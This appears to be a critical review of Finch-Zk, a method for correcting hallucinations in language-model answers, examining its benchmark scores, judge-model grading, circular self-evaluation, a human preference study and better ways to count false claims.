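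Another result supports using several models. When Claude wrote all the samples itself, correction left its score unchanged at 71.7 percent. The score rose only when other models contributed samples, as one would expect if they supplied knowledge that Claude lacked. But the difference is again only eight questions.

Accuracy also depended on the number of samples. With three samples per question, Claude got 138 right, four fewer than without correction. With five it got 141, and with twenty, 156. Goel and colleagues say the three-sample version maintains accuracy, but their count of right answers doesn't support that.

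### Better grades from a judge

An answer can choose the right option and still contain false statements, so Goel and colleagues also had a judge model grade the full answers. The judge was given the dataset's explanation of the correct answer. It accepted 85 of Llama's 198 original answers and 180 (90.9 percent) of the corrected ones, a relative increase reported as "+111.8%". The number of answers that chose the right option rose by 12.6 percent in relative terms.

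Only 152 of the corrected answers chose the right option, so the judge must have accepted at least 28 that chose a wrong one. Before the correction, it had rejected at least 50 answers that chose the right one. The program may have misread some of the 28, for example if the rewrite no longer stated its choice in the expected form. The judge called any others accurate even though they reached the wrong conclusion. The 111.8 percent figure therefore doesn't show that factual accuracy doubled, let alone how many hallucinations the correction removed.

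The grade also depended heavily on which model did the rewriting. When Llama instead of Claude rewrote Claude's answers, the share that the judge accepted rose from 59.1 to 90.4 percent, but the number of correct final choices fell from 150 to 148. The judge may simply have accepted Llama's way of rewriting more readily. Goel and colleagues suggest that a different model can correct biases that the original would repeat, but if that were the main reason, the number of correct final choices should have risen.

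In another test, where Claude reasoned at length before answering, correction raised the number of right options from 143 to 159, but the judge's grade fell from 65.7 to 64.7 percent.

Length might explain part of the judge's behaviour. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had models rank answers to medical questions and found that doubling an answer's length improved its rank by 1.3 places. But *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the preference for longer answers varies by model, and that a Claude judge slightly preferred shorter ones. Goel and colleagues don't give the lengths of the GPQA rewrites, so the explanation is hard to check.

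Judges can also be too generous to plausible reasoning. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes cases where a judge identified the key error in a student's solution but still scored it too high. Some judges with a reference are more often too strict. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), reference-based judging was too lenient on 5 of 624 answers to open questions and too strict on 66. Long scientific explanations may be harder to grade than those answers.

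A third measure used Finch-Zk's own detector. The share of answers it classified as accurate rose from 63.1 to 92.4 percent for Llama and from 69.7 to 80.3 percent for Claude. This evaluation is circular because the correction removes disagreements with the samples, and the detector then checks for disagreements with samples.

Suppose an answer correctly dates a bridge to 1931, but nine of ten samples give 1932. The sentence gets a hallucination score of 0.95. If the improver changes the year to 1932, the score falls to 0.18, even though the sentence is now false. Drawing new samples for the second check wouldn't help much if the same models repeated their mistake.

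*DoGMaTiQ* (2026) warns that circular judgements can inflate results even when researchers don't intend them, for instance when the same model writes and grades a text. In *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), which tests ways to reduce hallucinations in industrial use, GPT-5-chat writes two versions of an answer and then grades one as better than, the same as or worse than the other. Feng's figure of 24.5 percent also rests on a circular judgement, because the detector that selected the statements also graded the edits.

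### Which answer people preferred

To address this concern, Goel and colleagues ran a small human study. Claude 4 Sonnet answered 50 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, and Finch-Zk rewrote each answer using three samples. Three annotators with graduate-level education compared the two versions without knowing which was which, and could look up facts. They preferred the rewrite for 42 of the 50 questions. The 95 percent confidence interval for that share is about 71 to 92 percent, so the preference is unlikely to be due to chance.

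The study shows that people preferred the rewrites, but not that the rewrites contained fewer false statements. The annotators chose between whole answers, and Goel and colleagues report no count of errors in either version. The rewrites were also about 50% longer, averaging 229 tokens compared with 153. Annotators praised their accuracy, detail and completeness, and a single preference doesn't show how much each of these mattered. In the eight cases where annotators preferred the original, the question was typically simple and the extra detail unnecessary.

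*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that longer explanations made users more confident in a model's answers, even though the answers were no more accurate. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators tended to favor dense answers with many references, and sometimes missed the errors in them.

Longer answers also give a model more opportunities to be wrong. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths and checked each claim against Wikipedia and Google. These sources supported 94.5 percent of the claims at 100 words, 92.2 percent at 200 words and 90.5 percent at about 500 words. Their experiments suggest that the model uses its most reliable facts first and less reliable ones later.

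Finch-Zk's rewrites draw on several models, so their extra details may be more reliable than those a single model would add. But even if the share of false claims stays the same, an answer with 50 percent more claims contains 50 percent more false ones.

### Counting false statements

A direct test would count false statements before and after the correction. People who don't know which version they are reading would split each answer into individual claims and check them against reliable sources. They would also record which true claims the rewrite removed or made vaguer, and how often the model declined to answer. Hypothetical results for three rewrites of the same set of answers show why these extra counts matter.

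| Version | True claims | False claims | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Half of all claims removed | 450 | 50 | 10% |
| More detail added | 1,380 | 120 | 8% |
| 40 errors corrected | 940 | 60 | 6% |

A reported reduction in hallucination can refer to the number of false claims or to their share of all claims. Removing half of the claims, true and false alike, could count as a 50 percent reduction, although what remains is no more reliable. Adding detail can lower the share of false claims while increasing their number. Correcting errors lowers both without losing information.

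Real tests have produced similar distortions. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, reproduced five ways of training models to make fewer factual errors and compared them on Llama 3.1 8B. On biographies, the model trained with the most precise method had 37 percent of its claims supported, compared with 35 percent for the original model. But its answers contained an average of only 0.4 supported claims, compared with 12 for the original. Another method raised accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions from 18.1 to 21.5 percent because the model declined more questions, but accuracy over all the questions fell slightly, from 3.4 to 3.2 percent. Amatya and colleagues found no substantial gain from any of the five methods, and recommend reporting the number of claims and the abstention rate alongside factuality scores.

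*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports that an instruction to abstain reduced hallucinations to zero for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, from a baseline of 30 to 50 percent across the models tested. But the two models also declined 10 percent of the questions they should have answered.

A reported reduction also depends on how claims are labeled true or false. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for the methods that gave long answers. On claims where two human annotators agreed, their automated checker was correct on 97 percent of the claims it accepted but only 65 percent of those it rejected. An automated count of false claims could therefore include many true ones, and a rewrite might appear to remove errors just by leaving out facts that are hard to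 find online.

Researchers also need a control to show that detection contributed to the improvement. The same improver could rewrite each answer using the samples but without a list of suspect sentences. Goel and colleagues ran something close to this on GPQA by leaving out the sentence-by-sentence correction. Claude got 144 questions right this way, 150 with the full method, and 142 with no correction at all. Most of the small gain seems to have come from correcting the flagged sentences, though a difference of six questions is weak evidence.

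Researchers should compare a method that can decline to answer with simpler ways of declining. Yona and colleagues point out that many reported reductions in hallucination come from raising the threshold for answering, which removes right answers along with wrong ones. They recommend plotting how many right answers remain at each error rate. For example, if 5 percent of the answers a new method gives are wrong, it should keep more right answers than the old method does with a threshold strict enough to reach the same error rate.
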